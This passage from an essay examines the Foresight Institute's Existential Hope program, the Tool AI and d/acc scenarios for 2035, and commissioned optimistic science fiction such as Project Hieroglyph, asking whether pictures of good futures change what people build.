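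For example, suppose country A pictures railways and country B pictures hospitals. Over ten years, A expands its railways by 30% and its hospitals by 20%, while B expands its railways by 5% and its hospitals by 15%. A expanded both more than B did, perhaps because it is richer. But A's railways grew 10 points more than its hospitals, while B's grew 10 points less. Neither A's wealth nor the price of steel can explain this 20-point difference.

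The picture might still have had no effect, because governments often describe a project after deciding to pay for it. To rule this out, researchers need pictures that reached some places and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found such a case in *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012). The Brazilian network Globo, whose soap operas mostly showed women with one child or none, reached different parts of the country in different years. Birth rates fell in places that received its signal relative to places that did not yet have it. This is good evidence that pictures of family life can change what families do, though having fewer children does not require a whole society to act together.

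Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Pictures help bring about what they describe | More progress on pictured goals, even where the pictures arrived by accident |
| General confidence helps | More progress on all goals alike |
| Success produces hopeful texts | Progress first, pictures afterward |
| Governments describe what they have already decided to do | More progress on pictured goals, but not where the pictures arrived by accident |

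Researchers could go further by running an experiment with a few hundred towns that face the same problem, such as frequent flooding. They would divide the towns at random into three groups. Residents of the first group would get a detailed picture of their town after it had solved the problem, residents of the second would get a detailed warning of what will happen if it does not, and residents of the third would get only the technical facts. Five years later, the researchers would count what each town had built. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take about 200 towns, so the experiment would be expensive, but it would directly test whether a hopeful picture gets people to do something that a credible warning does not.

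## Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program

The Existential Hope program starts from the strong version of the steering claim. Its staff wrote that "we cannot create what we cannot imagine" in a workshop announcement, the Foresight Institute's *2023 Existential Hope Day* (2023). The program began in 2018 as one person's reading list and has grown to include a podcast, a newsletter, a fellowship, an online course and several prizes. The staff want picturing a good future to change what people choose to study, fund and build.

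### From a reading list to a program

Allison Duettmann, who now heads the Foresight Institute, started ExistentialHope.com as a set of Google Docs that anyone could comment on. For most topics, the launch article in Quartz gave readers something to read, to watch or hear, and to do. Someone interested in forecasting could read Philip Tetlock's *Superforecasting* and then make predictions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. According to Moore, the site had 24 topic pages by August 2018, on subjects from artificial intelligence to life extension.

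The site suggested actions readers could take, but its index could only collect existing visions of the future. The site later went dormant. From 2022 Beatrice Erkers, who had a background in publishing, led a redesign. The team planned to sort the old material, map future dangers and opportunities, list organizations working toward good futures, and send subscribers a monthly digest. The program then began to produce its own visions of the future.

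In a 2023 forum post, Erkers and Vilhelm Skoglund explained why pictures of desirable futures might attract people to work on the long-term future. Many early thinkers about existential risk, including Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, were transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities. Erkers and Skoglund suggested that these thinkers worried about losing the future because they had a sense of how good it could be. They quoted Sandberg as saying that "you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it".

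These examples show that hope and concern can go together, but they include only people who ended up worried. Many others have expected wonderful things from technology and never worked on its risks. Testing whether hope leads people to work on those risks would require counting both groups.

### The 2023 workshop and its scenarios

On February 27, 2023, Foresight held Existential Hope Day in San Francisco, timed to follow a conference for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The staff wrote in the invitation, *Existential Hope Day*, that they wanted effective altruists to bring their ideas about risk into scientific discussions and learn facts from the scientists. The speakers included Michael Nielsen, the philosopher Toby Ord and the economist Robin Hanson. Visitors could also try a virtual-reality gallery and a scent workshop.

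The attendees wrote six short scenarios of a good future, which *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) includes in full. One, "Good Singularity", is named after the singularity, a point at which technology starts to advance extremely fast. In it, technology grows at the "optimum rate" and stays aligned with human values. Everyone receives a basic income, wildlife is safe, and a "true truth system" makes all parts of society transparent and accountable. Better schools, families, banks, governments and arts have helped bring this about.

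Ten years into the scenario, there are fewer wars, Congress has higher approval ratings, activist groups form faster and the economy is thriving. There are also "windfall trusts", presumably funds that share out the profits from AI. After fifty years, the truth system is fully in place and the world is more peaceful and just.

The timetable is the best part of "Good Singularity", because anyone can check in 2033 whether there are fewer wars or whether Americans think better of Congress. The rest leaves out almost everything a reader would need to judge this future or help build it. For example, the attendees did not say who runs the truth system or what happens to people who dispute its findings. A government could use a single official truth system to silence its critics. The attendees also did not say who decides the optimum rate of technological growth, or how anyone would slow down a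 company that exceeds it. Whether faster activism is good depends on what the activists want.

The windfall trusts, for example, would be easier to judge if the scenario gave a few more details. It could say that Congress had passed a law in 2029 requiring AI companies to pay a fifth of their profits above a certain level into a public trust, and that every adult received an equal share. Readers could then estimate the payments, ask whether the companies would move abroad, and notice that people outside the United States got nothing.

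Some of the other scenarios have more detail about daily life. In "Multigenerational Habitat in Space", people play zero-gravity sports and keep fish ponds aboard their spaceships. In "Flying Cows", electric bicycles fly along paths over the countryside. That scenario also lists climate change and corporate control of AI among the problems people had to overcome, but does not explain how they did it. The six scenarios mostly describe good results but not the institutions that would produce them. However, the organizers had asked only for a clearer idea of what positive futures might look like, and part of a one-day event was too little time to develop a workable plan.

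### The 2024 hackathon

On February 5 and 6, 2024, Foresight held an event solely on designing institutions that could guide transformative AI. It brought 61 people, counting mentors and judges, to San Francisco's Salesforce Tower. They included AI researchers, policy experts and entrepreneurs. The co-host was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks and also campaigns on AI policy.

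*Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon* (Erkers, 2024) describes how the hackathon worked. Participants first listed goals for transformative AI, voted on which kinds mattered most, and looked for institutions that already pursued them. They then formed teams around nine goals, sketched an institution for each, and had other people look for weaknesses in the designs. Each team made a small prototype, such as a policy draft or a survey, and planned how to turn it into a working organization, with milestones and a rough budget. Six judges scored the institutions for impact, feasibility and the quality of the prototype.

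Half of the 142 votes on goals went to global governance (40) and safe and ethical development (31). The goal of picturing futures and planning for different scenarios tied for last with 14. So even at an event about hope, many participants thought a good future depended first on agreements and safeguards. This fits Greaves's point that raising existential hope and reducing existential risk are often the same act.

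The judges gave $10,000 to the Flourishing Foundation, whose team wanted to measure whether AI products improve people's lives and certify those that do. Many consumer technology companies measure success by "engagement", or how much people use a product. The certificate would give them a reason to design their products differently, but only if customers cared about it.

Two other teams received $5,000 each. The Global Deliberation Coordinator planned to bring together a representative sample of the world's population to discuss hard questions and advise governments, companies and international organizations. The third winner, which took the name Transformative Simulations Research Institute, planned to use war games and role-play to study how people and societies might respond to powerful AI. Three months after the event, *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* (Duettmann and Erkers,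 2024) reported that all three teams were developing their proposals into institutions.

These proposals are much more useful than the 2023 scenarios because they identify who would act and what they would do first. They also show how a picture of the future could affect what people build. For example, a developer can test a product against a published measure of wellbeing, but cannot do much with the idea of a society that supports everyone.

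### The worldbuilding course

Worldbuilding means working out a future society in consistent detail, including its institutions, technology and daily life. Novelists do it to make their settings believable, and the program uses it to get people who are not AI experts to think about where AI might lead. FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* describes an earlier contest, with up to $100,000 in prizes, in which entrants had to map a path from the present to a desirable 2045 with strong AI. Foresight then taught a live online course about the world of 2045, and its *Allison Duettmann on Existential Hope* describes the course as interactive.

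In April 2025 Foresight and FLI released a free course on the teaching website Udemy that people can take on their own in about an hour and a half. Lecturers include the economist Anton Korinek on jobs, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner on who decides AI's future, and Ada Palmer on storytelling. The course is mainly for newcomers. A team member, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elte, told readers already worried about AI that it would probably not teach them new concepts.

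Every participant starts from the description of 2035 in Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet*. In this scenario, AI is powerful but still a tool under human direction, and it speeds up work in medicine, energy, materials and space. Automation has disrupted office work, policies such as a basic income have not kept up, and many people are being left behind. Participants then build a better version of that world in five steps.

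1. The nurse identifies something that gives her hope, explains why it matters, and turns it into a one-sentence vision. She chooses faster diagnosis and writes, "To give every village clinic test results on the day a patient arrives."
2. She picks a technology and explains what problem it solves, how it changes life in 2035 and how AI makes it more useful. She also has to say whether the AI assists people or replaces them, who develops it, and what side effects it has. She picks a portable blood analyzer whose AI helps nurses interpret the results. The health ministry pays for it, and the district hospital lays off laboratory staff.
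3. She lists three to five values and designs a governance mechanism that protects at least two of them. Her values are fairness, privacy and accountability. She gives an elected patients' board the power to suspend the analyzer if it makes more mistakes with one group of patients than with others.
4. She works out how this future came about, a method called backcasting because it starts from the result and reasons back to the present. In her account, twenty clinics test the analyzer in 2030, the government funds it nationally in 2033, and every clinic has one in 2035. She also has to find an obstacle, alternative paths, an action that someone could take today, and the part of her plan that is too idealistic.
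5. She puts the pieces together, adding a second technology, a part of the economy that has changed, and a major crisis that people overcame. She explains why the future is desirable and criticizes it once more. She can then submit it to the program's online gallery, anonymously if she prefers.

This method corrects several faults of "Good Singularity". The nurse cannot stop at a cheerful result, because the worksheet requires an institution, dates, side effects and a crisis. Asking what someone could do today also connects the distant future to a present decision.

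But she could fill in every line without saying what the analyzers cost, who opposes them or how the laboratory staff will earn a living. She is also the main judge of her own plan. The course offers a lecture on red teaming (attacking a plan to find its weaknesses) and optional stress-testing tools. But unlike the hackathon teams, someone who took the course alone would have no one else to challenge the plan, and would still miss objections that a colleague from the laboratory would raise immediately.

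The course's largest omission is in its starting description, which assumes that AI remains under human direction without explaining how. In *FLI launches worldbuilding contest with $100,000 in prizes*, FLI had asked contestants to explain how their worlds avoided an AI arms race and kept artificial general intelligence safe. Course participants begin with that problem solved. This makes the exercise manageable for newcomers and leaves them free to think about jobs and fairness, which would matter even if AI were safe. But if keeping AI under control proves to be the hardest part of reaching a good 2035, their plans leave it out. The program's separate AI Pathways reports examine a future built on tool AI in more depth.

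The starting description rightly does not treat control of AI as a solution to unemployment. A tool that lets one accountant do the work of ten may leave nine without a job, even if it works exactly as instructed. Participants therefore have to think about who benefits from AI as well as who controls it.

In 2026 the program added a $10,000 AI Futures Challenge for people who had completed the course, with entries due June 30. According to Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, the best world would win $5,000, and five other prizes of $1,000 each would include one for the best institution and one for the best transformed part of the economy. The staff would judge entries on imagination, ambition grounded in reality, coherence and hopefulness.

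The gallery had ten pages at that time, with eight entries on the first, so it probably held between 73 and 80. One of the first eight was a test of the submission form. Two others described worlds that had replaced centralized corporate networks, one of them with open-source AI. Participants may have reached this idea independently, and it may be a good one. But the challenge allowed them to use AI tools, which could also make their worlds more alike, as Fazelpour and Magnani would fear. The program could check for this effect by asking entrants how they used AI and comparing the variety of worlds made with and without it.

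### The podcast, newsletter, fellowship and meme prize

On the *Existential Hope* podcast, Duettmann and Erkers ask scientists, founders and philosophers what a positive future looks like and how their work contributes to it. Guests have included the physicist David Deutsch, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the protein designer David Baker. Some recent episodes cover things people have already done. In one, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discusses how ordinary citizens dealt with a wave of AI deepfakes. In another, two guests explain how a board game helps Google DeepMind plan for AI in science. Listeners in government or research could copy either approach without first agreeing on what society should look like in fifty years.

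The newsletter has over 17,000 subscribers, according to the Foresight Institute's page *Existential Hope*. It sends them podcast episodes, reading lists, and opportunities to contribute, such as events and grants. The program's staff describe the intended readers as a new generation of "doers". They want to help these readers find a place in the future and keep them "informed, inspired, and connected".

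Each year the fellowship supports about seven early-career scientists and entrepreneurs for twelve months. Of all the program's activities, it is the most direct way to help create something new, because fellows are already working on their own projects and do not need to persuade anyone else to start one.

The Meme Prize is meant to reach the largest audience. Foresight launched it because memes spread ideas quickly and dystopian ones already shape how people picture the future, according to the announcement in Authorlink's *10k prize for a meme*. The 2026 round offered $10,000 for a picture, a video of less than two minutes or a short text about a realistic and hopeful future, with a deadline of November 1. Entrants had to post their work publicly without paying to promote it. Existential Hope says that its staff choose the finalists and the Foresight community votes for the winner, so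 the vote shows what people who already support the program enjoy. Because the entries are public, Foresight could also count how often strangers shared them, which would be a better test of whether they reach a wider audience.

### Outputs and outcomes

Nobody outside the program appears to have published an evaluation of its effects. The program's own figures almost all measure outputs, meaning how much it has produced or how many people it has reached. Outcomes are changes in what people do, such as starting a project or making a different decision. The table pairs some of the outputs with outcomes that would show an effect.

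| Activity | Output | Outcome that would show an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | Over 17,000 subscribers | Readers change what they study or work on |
| Hackathon | Nine prototypes and $20,000 in grants | A winning institution changes a product or policy |
| Worldbuilding course | About 75 worlds in the gallery | Participants carry out the actions they propose |
| Fellowship | About seven fellows a year | Fellows start projects they would otherwise have missed |

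The three institutions from the hackathon come closest to an outcome. Their teams left with a plan and some money and were still working three months later, but that is too soon to tell whether any of them will influence an AI company or a government. The grants were also small, since $10,000 would not pay one professional in San Francisco for long.

Worldbuilding may have led to action elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said that several of its policy initiatives began at a 2019 worldbuilding event, the Augmented Intelligence Summit, though it said so while advertising a worldbuilding contest. FLI also had the staff and money to act on a good idea. Most people who take a free online course do not, so the result may not carry over to them.

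There is less evidence about the course itself. In a comment on its launch announcement, *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*, one participant wrote after the first part that describing a vision of the future "felt really empowering". That is encouraging, but it is one person's feeling early in the course, and people can feel empowered without doing anything differently.

The program also doesn't deserve credit for everything its participants achieve. Fin Moorhouse attended the hackathon, became an Existential Hope Fellow and co-wrote *No Easy Eutopia*, but he was already a researcher at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on the long-term future. Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo, who later argued for visions of AI based on wellbeing, also attended. The impressive list of former participants could mean that the event helped them, or that Foresight is good at inviting people who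 would have done such work anyway.

In July 2026 FLI published a grant of $485,000 to expand the program. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) gives the purpose as creating "compelling, actionable visions" that can guide technology, with more participation from around the world. Wider participation would address a weakness, since the 2023 attendees used the popularity of the US Congress as one measure of the world's progress. The grant shows that FLI has confidence in the program, but FLI is not independent of it. FLI co-hosted the hackathon, supplied two of its six judges, and helped create the course.

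The program's effects are hard to measure because a picture of the future may take years to influence anyone, and people rarely know exactly what changed their minds. elteerkers and Skoglund acknowledge that trying to bring about very good futures may provide even less feedback than trying to reduce existential risk. They also argue that so few people have tried this work that more of it would teach us a lot. That is a good argument for experimenting, but people will learn from the work only if someone records the results.

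Foresight could record some of the program's effects with little effort. Each participant already uses the worksheet to name an action that someone could take today, so staff could write to participants six months later and ask whether they or anyone else had taken it. For the fellowship, staff could rank the applicants and choose by lottery among those who nearly qualify. If the winners had started more projects than the losers two years later, the fellowship would be the likely reason. With seven places a year, this would take a long time to give a clear answer. The course has no limit on places, so Foresight could randomly assign volunteers to take it now or a year from now and compare what the two groups do in the meantime.

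## Two pathways to 2035 as a worked example

Existential Hope's most detailed pictures of a good future are two reports on where AI could lead by 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both, and the program published them in 2025 under the name AI Pathways. In one, people build powerful AI but keep it a tool. In the other, they speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, an approach its supporters call d/acc. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the reports as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements.

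### Interviews, feedback and forecasts

Petrini and Erkers interviewed researchers, technologists and decision-makers for Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, and revised its reports through several rounds of feedback. *AI Pathways* lists 13 contributors for each report. The Tool AI contributors include Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped coin "existential eucatastrophe", and people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The d/acc contributors include Vitalik Buterin, who introduced the idea of d/acc. Contributors did not necessarily endorse the final reports.

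In the Tool AI report, Petrini and Erkers wrote that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. Experts who agree to help with such a project may favor the idea more than their colleagues do. In the comments on the Foresight Institute's launch post, David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after catastrophes, noted that a ban on AI agents had received only one of 39 votes in a survey he ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, though the survey question implied a permanent ban. Erkers replied that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution, which would leave people free to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) later, when society was better prepared for it. The experts' preference is therefore better evidence of support for delaying AGI than for never building it.

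The forecasting website Metaculus published questions about key milestones in each scenario, and Foresight offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on them. Paying for comments was sensible because a good objection is useful immediately, whereas nobody can judge a forecast about 2030 until then. The competition ended in November 2025, but people can still submit forecasts until 2030, halfway to the scenarios' end date. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had already combined scenarios with forecasts at a workshop also called AI Pathways. According to Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*, that project looked for policies to reduce existential risk.

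### The Tool AI pathway

The idea of tool AI dates back to at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which finds and displays a route but leaves the driving to a person. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded both FLI and Metaculus and contributed to the Tool AI report, offers a more precise version. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep The Future Human*, he argues that developers should not build systems with all three, and that systems with two need careful management. His proposal would still allow many systems, including narrow ones and "oracles" that only answer questions. Aguirre adds that tools are not automatically safe, and compares the choice between tools and AGI to one between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

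Petrini and Erkers assume that such systems could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. This assumption is most plausible where the hard part is prediction. For example, a model that predicts which molecules will bind to a protein can save a chemist years of work without taking any action itself, such as ordering chemicals. The assumption is less plausible where the hard part is carrying out thousands of small steps, because a tool that waits for a person at each step saves them much less time.

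The pathway's economic institutions include national and regional "capital dividend funds", which would own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay the dividends to citizens. Denkenberger thought these funds very important, since people without wages could still have income and influence as owners. Petrini and Erkers accept that poverty would remain a problem. Denkenberger was more optimistic, expecting demand for physical work to lift most people out of poverty until robots could do nearly all of that work.

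The benefit of such a fund would depend on its size. Suppose a country of 250 million adults puts $1 trillion of shares into one, and the shares pay 3% a year. Each adult would receive $120 a year. Paying each adult $1,000 a month would take $100 trillion of shares, more than all American listed companies were worth in 2025. A fund could replace wages only if automation made the companies far more valuable or the public owned a very large part of them.

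American politicians and executives had begun debating similar funds by 2026. In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, the investor Scott Stanford reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants every major AI lab to put half its stock into a sovereign wealth fund, and that Sam Altman has discussed giving up a stake in OpenAI. Stanford complains that these plans leave the shares with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have published policy frameworks in favor of sharing the gains from AI widely. The idea was not new, as Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982.

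The assumption of limited autonomy has held up much less well. In 2025 Aguirre could still describe most AI systems as tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something" (TWiT, *Beyond Tool AI*). By late 2026 the leading models work as agents, alone and in large teams. The evaluator METR rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it put public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

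If a tool is a system that does nothing between instructions, the industry has already left the Tool AI pathway. But a system can work for a long time without having the power to change things. Suppose a hospital gives an agent a copy of its records, and the agent works all night without supervision, testing surgery schedules, and offers the manager three in the morning. The agent cannot cancel anyone's operation, though it could do so in a second if it had access to the live booking system. The hospital can keep control by limiting the agent's access, even if it doesn't limit how long the agent works.

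Aguirre's more recent proposals fit this looser idea of a tool. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026), he calls for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, with legal liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the AI. All of this is still possible in a world full of agents, but keeping human control meaningful is difficult. The manager can compare three schedules but cannot check the thousands of steps that produced them, and may soon approve whichever one the agent recommends.

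### Why companies prefer agents

Competition is the main reason to doubt that companies will stay with tools. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will beat tools economically because a tool has to wait for a slow human and because systems that can act also learn better.

As AI gets faster, waiting for human approval takes up a larger share of the time a job needs. Suppose a job needs 100 approvals and each takes a person three minutes, for a total of five hours. If the AI's own work takes ten hours, the approvals lengthen the job to 15 hours. If a faster model does the same work in ten minutes, they lengthen it to five hours and ten minutes, 31 times as long as the work alone. A company that insists on human approval therefore falls further behind a competitor that skips it with each faster model.

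Supporters of Tool AI reply that law can change what is profitable. In the Existential Hope Podcast's *Tools or Agents?* (2025), Erkers and Allison Duettmann had Aguirre stress-test the pathway, discussing incentives, liability and design choices. To see roughly how liability would work, suppose an agent saves a company $1 million a year compared with a tool, but brings a 1% chance each year of doing $200 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is $2 million a year, so the company will choose the agent only if it does not have to pay for that damage.

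However, a company that owns only $50 million can never pay more than that. Its expected cost is $500,000 a year, so it will choose the agent anyway. Even the richest company has the same problem if the possible damage is a worldwide catastrophe, because afterward there might be no court to sue in. Liability is thus a good answer for accidents that a company could afford to pay for. For anything larger, Tool AI needs rules that bind competitors at the same time, so Aguirre also wants international cooperation. Companies seem unlikely to follow this pathway by themselves, but governments might still require it.

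### The d/acc pathway

Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, introduced d/acc in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Buterin (2023) agreed that technology does enormous good but made an exception for AI, which he thought called for unusual care. He complained that people on both sides of the AI debate kept proposing to give a few people great power and hope they used it wisely (quoted in Unchained).

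A year later, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explained why he thinks the parts belong together. Where attack is easier than defense, free societies tend to end in war or in rule by the strongest, so anyone who wants to spread power also needs good defenses. But if defense is centrally controlled, the center may itself be the danger. Slowing technology would delay its benefits and let whoever cheated get ahead. He also conceded that safety is not enough to make the world great, and that people need a positive vision of what to do with it.

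In his own picture of 2042, a new virus appears. Wastewater monitoring and open-source analysis have already stopped two earlier outbreaks, but this time prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. An update lets pocket air testers detect the virus. Someone with an immune condition uses an AI assistant on their own device that recommends only restaurants with clean air. Thousands of people share the air data, which cryptography keeps private. Instructions are due within weeks for a vaccine that any modern hospital could make. Two months later the outbreak is over, because about 60% of people wore masks when their tester beeped and stayed home when they were infected.

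Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If 60% of people took perfect precautions and passed the virus to nobody, the average would still be 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the outbreak would grow. If air filters first cut the average to 1.5, those 60% would need to prevent only about 56% of their own transmissions to bring it below 1. The filters account for most of the reduction and require no effort from individuals, so a city that wanted this future would have reason to start with ventilation.

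Petrini and Erkers also apply d/acc to energy, food and science. In their scenario, neighborhoods run small grids with solar panels and batteries. These stay connected to the main grid but can disconnect at once if it fails, and they earn money by storing cheap power and selling it when prices rise. Container farms and seed cooperatives supplement large farms. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, companies and prediction markets, so that no single institution can end a career. Cheaper technology and new sources of income make this possible, and the most successful projects sell services to the existing grid instead of trying to leave it.

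Denkenberger agreed with that last point but doubted much of the rest. He wrote that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of power and that farming under artificial light is inefficient. He also expected most scientists to prefer to specialize.

The objection about batteries is stronger than it first appears, because the income that makes a small grid profitable pays for only hours of backup. A house that uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day needs 90 stored to get through a three-day power cut. Buying power cheaply at noon and using it in the evening might take 10 of those each day. The other 80 would earn almost nothing until the grid failed, so someone has to pay for that storage out of savings. Petrini and Erkers foresaw that rich communities could keep the lights on for days while poor ones could not, which they call "resilience inequality."

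### Defense against whom?

When a technology spreads widely, so does the harm it can do. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a scenario called "Decentralised mayhem" in which open AI systems fuel cyberattacks until the public turns against the technology. Buterin accepts the danger and criticizes people who want decentralized AI but pay too little attention to defense. He proposes choosing technologies that are better at protecting than at destroying.

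That works well for an air filter, which is no use as a weapon, but much less well for a general AI model, which can find software weaknesses for people who want to fix them or people who want to exploit them. Buterin expected the most powerful models to remain closed, and by late 2026 they have, but their lead is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed models. For cybersecurity skills, including hacking, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. Defenders have that long to prepare for a new ability before anyone with enough hardware can use it without supervision.

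Defense has also advanced. Buterin had named formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, as an important tool. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its AI had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Anyone can benefit from the safer libraries, as d/acc requires. But Anthropic's model is closed, so the ability to produce the proofs is not widely shared.

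Buterin thought the best criticism of his first essay came from people who expected AGI within about three years. If they are right, there is no time to build all these defenses, and someone must also slow the dangerous technology down. His first proposal was liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks, to give them a strong motive to secure it. Militaries would probably escape such rules, which is a serious gap because he considers them the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

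If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would authorize every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own. Some of the most powerful states would have to accept a shutdown mechanism they did not control. Buterin calls both liability and the computing limits temporary, since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

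The d/acc pathway also depends on Tool AI more than the two reports suggest. Buterin wants developers to build AI as tools for now, and compares the kind he favors to a powered suit for the mind. Erkers discusses ways to combine the pathways in Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025). Combining them makes sense because limits on what agents are allowed to access would give people more time, and better defenses would reduce the harm when a limit failed.

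### What a date adds

Readers can learn from how a scenario with dates and stated assumptions turns out wrong, whereas almost no event could prove an inspiring essay wrong. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, also describes a hopeful 2029 in which slower, decentralized AI makes societies more resilient. The scenario assumes that AI abilities hit a hard ceiling and that agents struggle with complex tasks. Three years before that date, readers already know that societies won't become more resilient this way. They may still want that resilience, but they will have to find a way to achieve it in a world with capable agents.

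Milestones are most useful when they would be likely on one path and unlikely on others. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the world is heading for Tool AI. As a milestone, they choose a law, in force by 2030, that requires a person to approve certain actions by AI agents. They consider such a law 80% likely on that path and 20% likely otherwise. If the law passes, their estimate should rise from 10% to 31%. If it does not, it should fall to about 3%. Cheaper solar panels would be a poor milestone for d/acc, because panels will probably get cheaper whether or not the world follows that path.

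A forecast can also show supporters where to put their effort. If forecasters think cheap air testers are likely by 2030 but laws on clean indoor air are not, a donor should probably fund lawyers before engineers.

Meeting a milestone does not show that the future is good. A country could set up its capital dividend fund on schedule but pay each adult too little to improve their life much, such as $120 a year.

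## Optimistic fiction commissioned for technologists

Several organizations now pay for hopeful science fiction on the theory that engineers build what they see in stories. Stories might motivate engineers better than scenarios with dates and milestones, which let readers check a forecast but may not make an engineer want to build anything.

The novelist Neal Stephenson gave the theory its best-known form in his 2011 essay *Innovation Starvation*, where he worried that the United States had lost the ability to carry out large projects. He had watched the early Gemini missions as a small child and the last Space Shuttle launch at 51, yet nobody had gone to Mars and the country still depended on oil. When he raised this concern at a conference, Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, replied that science-fiction writers were the ones "slacking off". Crow thought scientists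 and engineers were ready to work and needed writers to supply big visions that made sense.

Stephenson describes two ways fiction might help. The "Inspiration Theory" is that it leads young people to choose careers in science and engineering. The "Hieroglyph Theory" is that it gives people already in those fields a plausible, fully worked-out picture of an invention and the world around it. Isaac Asimov's robots and Robert Heinlein's rocket ships are examples. Jim Karkanias of Microsoft Research compared them to hieroglyphs because they are simple symbols whose meaning everyone agrees on.

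A shared picture is useful because a large laboratory may employ thousands of people who each see only a small part of the problem. Managers can try to direct them all from the top, which Stephenson likens to running a modern economy out of a Politburo. If the employees have all read the same story, they can make many decisions themselves. Suppose an engineer designing the arm of a household robot has to choose between speed and gentleness. Someone who pictures Asimov's robots, which may not injure a human being, will choose gentleness without being told to, and so will the colleague who designs the legs. Nielsen's imagined technologies coordinate people in much the same way.

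Most of the evidence in Stephenson's essay, however, points to other causes of stagnation, which better stories for engineers would not fix. Managers avoid risks because shareholders might sue. People drop new ideas when a quick web search turns up an earlier attempt that either failed or led to a patent. The Cold War had forced governments to be bold, and a NASA veteran told Stephenson that the Moon landings were communism's greatest achievement.

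His best example counts against the theory. The Space Shuttle's external fuel tank nearly reached orbit on every flight, and space experts campaigned to keep the tanks in space and join them into a station far larger than today's. NASA let every tank burn up for technical and political reasons. The experts already shared a detailed picture of what they wanted to build, but they had no authority over the tanks.

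Stephenson also underrated small improvements. He complained that people had talked about solar power for decades but made only some progress. Over the next ten years, the price of solar panels fell by roughly 90%, largely because manufacturers kept refining the same basic product and building bigger factories.

### Project Hieroglyph

Stephenson founded Project Hieroglyph in 2012, based at Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination. Joey Eschrich, one of the project's managers, writes in Robohub's *Project Hieroglyph* (2014) that people already understand problems such as climate change and world hunger well, but that "a lack of imagination" keeps them from acting. This is doubtful, since many people can easily imagine a world without coal but disagree about who should pay for it.

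Stephenson's rules for authors barred "hackers, hyperspace, and holocaust", according to Wooster, who covered the project's Washington event in October 2014 for a science-fiction news site. That excluded cyberspace, technology that is impossible today, and ruined worlds. In a 2013 talk reported by File 770, Stephenson said the ideal subject was an innovation on which a young engineer could make substantial progress during a career. He had no trouble getting positive stories, but he found it hard to get authors to stop thinking about computers.

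The project paired writers with researchers, who worked as equal partners rather than just checking facts. Each story had a web page where experts responded to it and readers could argue with them. The writers therefore had knowledgeable critics, which people who take Foresight's course on their own lack.

Ed Finn and Kathryn Cramer edited the anthology, *Hieroglyph: Stories and Visions for a Better Future*, which came out in 2014 with 17 stories. In Cory Doctorow's story, hobbyists crowdfund robots that print a lunar base out of moon dust. In Vandana Singh's, networks of robots plug methane leaks on the floor of the Arctic Ocean. The critic who reviewed *Hieroglyph* for the Los Angeles Review of Books most admired Karl Schroeder's "Degrees of Freedom", in which the Haida, an indigenous people in Canada, use augmented reality (computer images laid over what a person sees) to make decisions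 together and stand up to the government. Most positive visions lack an institution that readers could try to copy, and Schroeder's story comes closest to providing one.

### A tower twenty kilometers high

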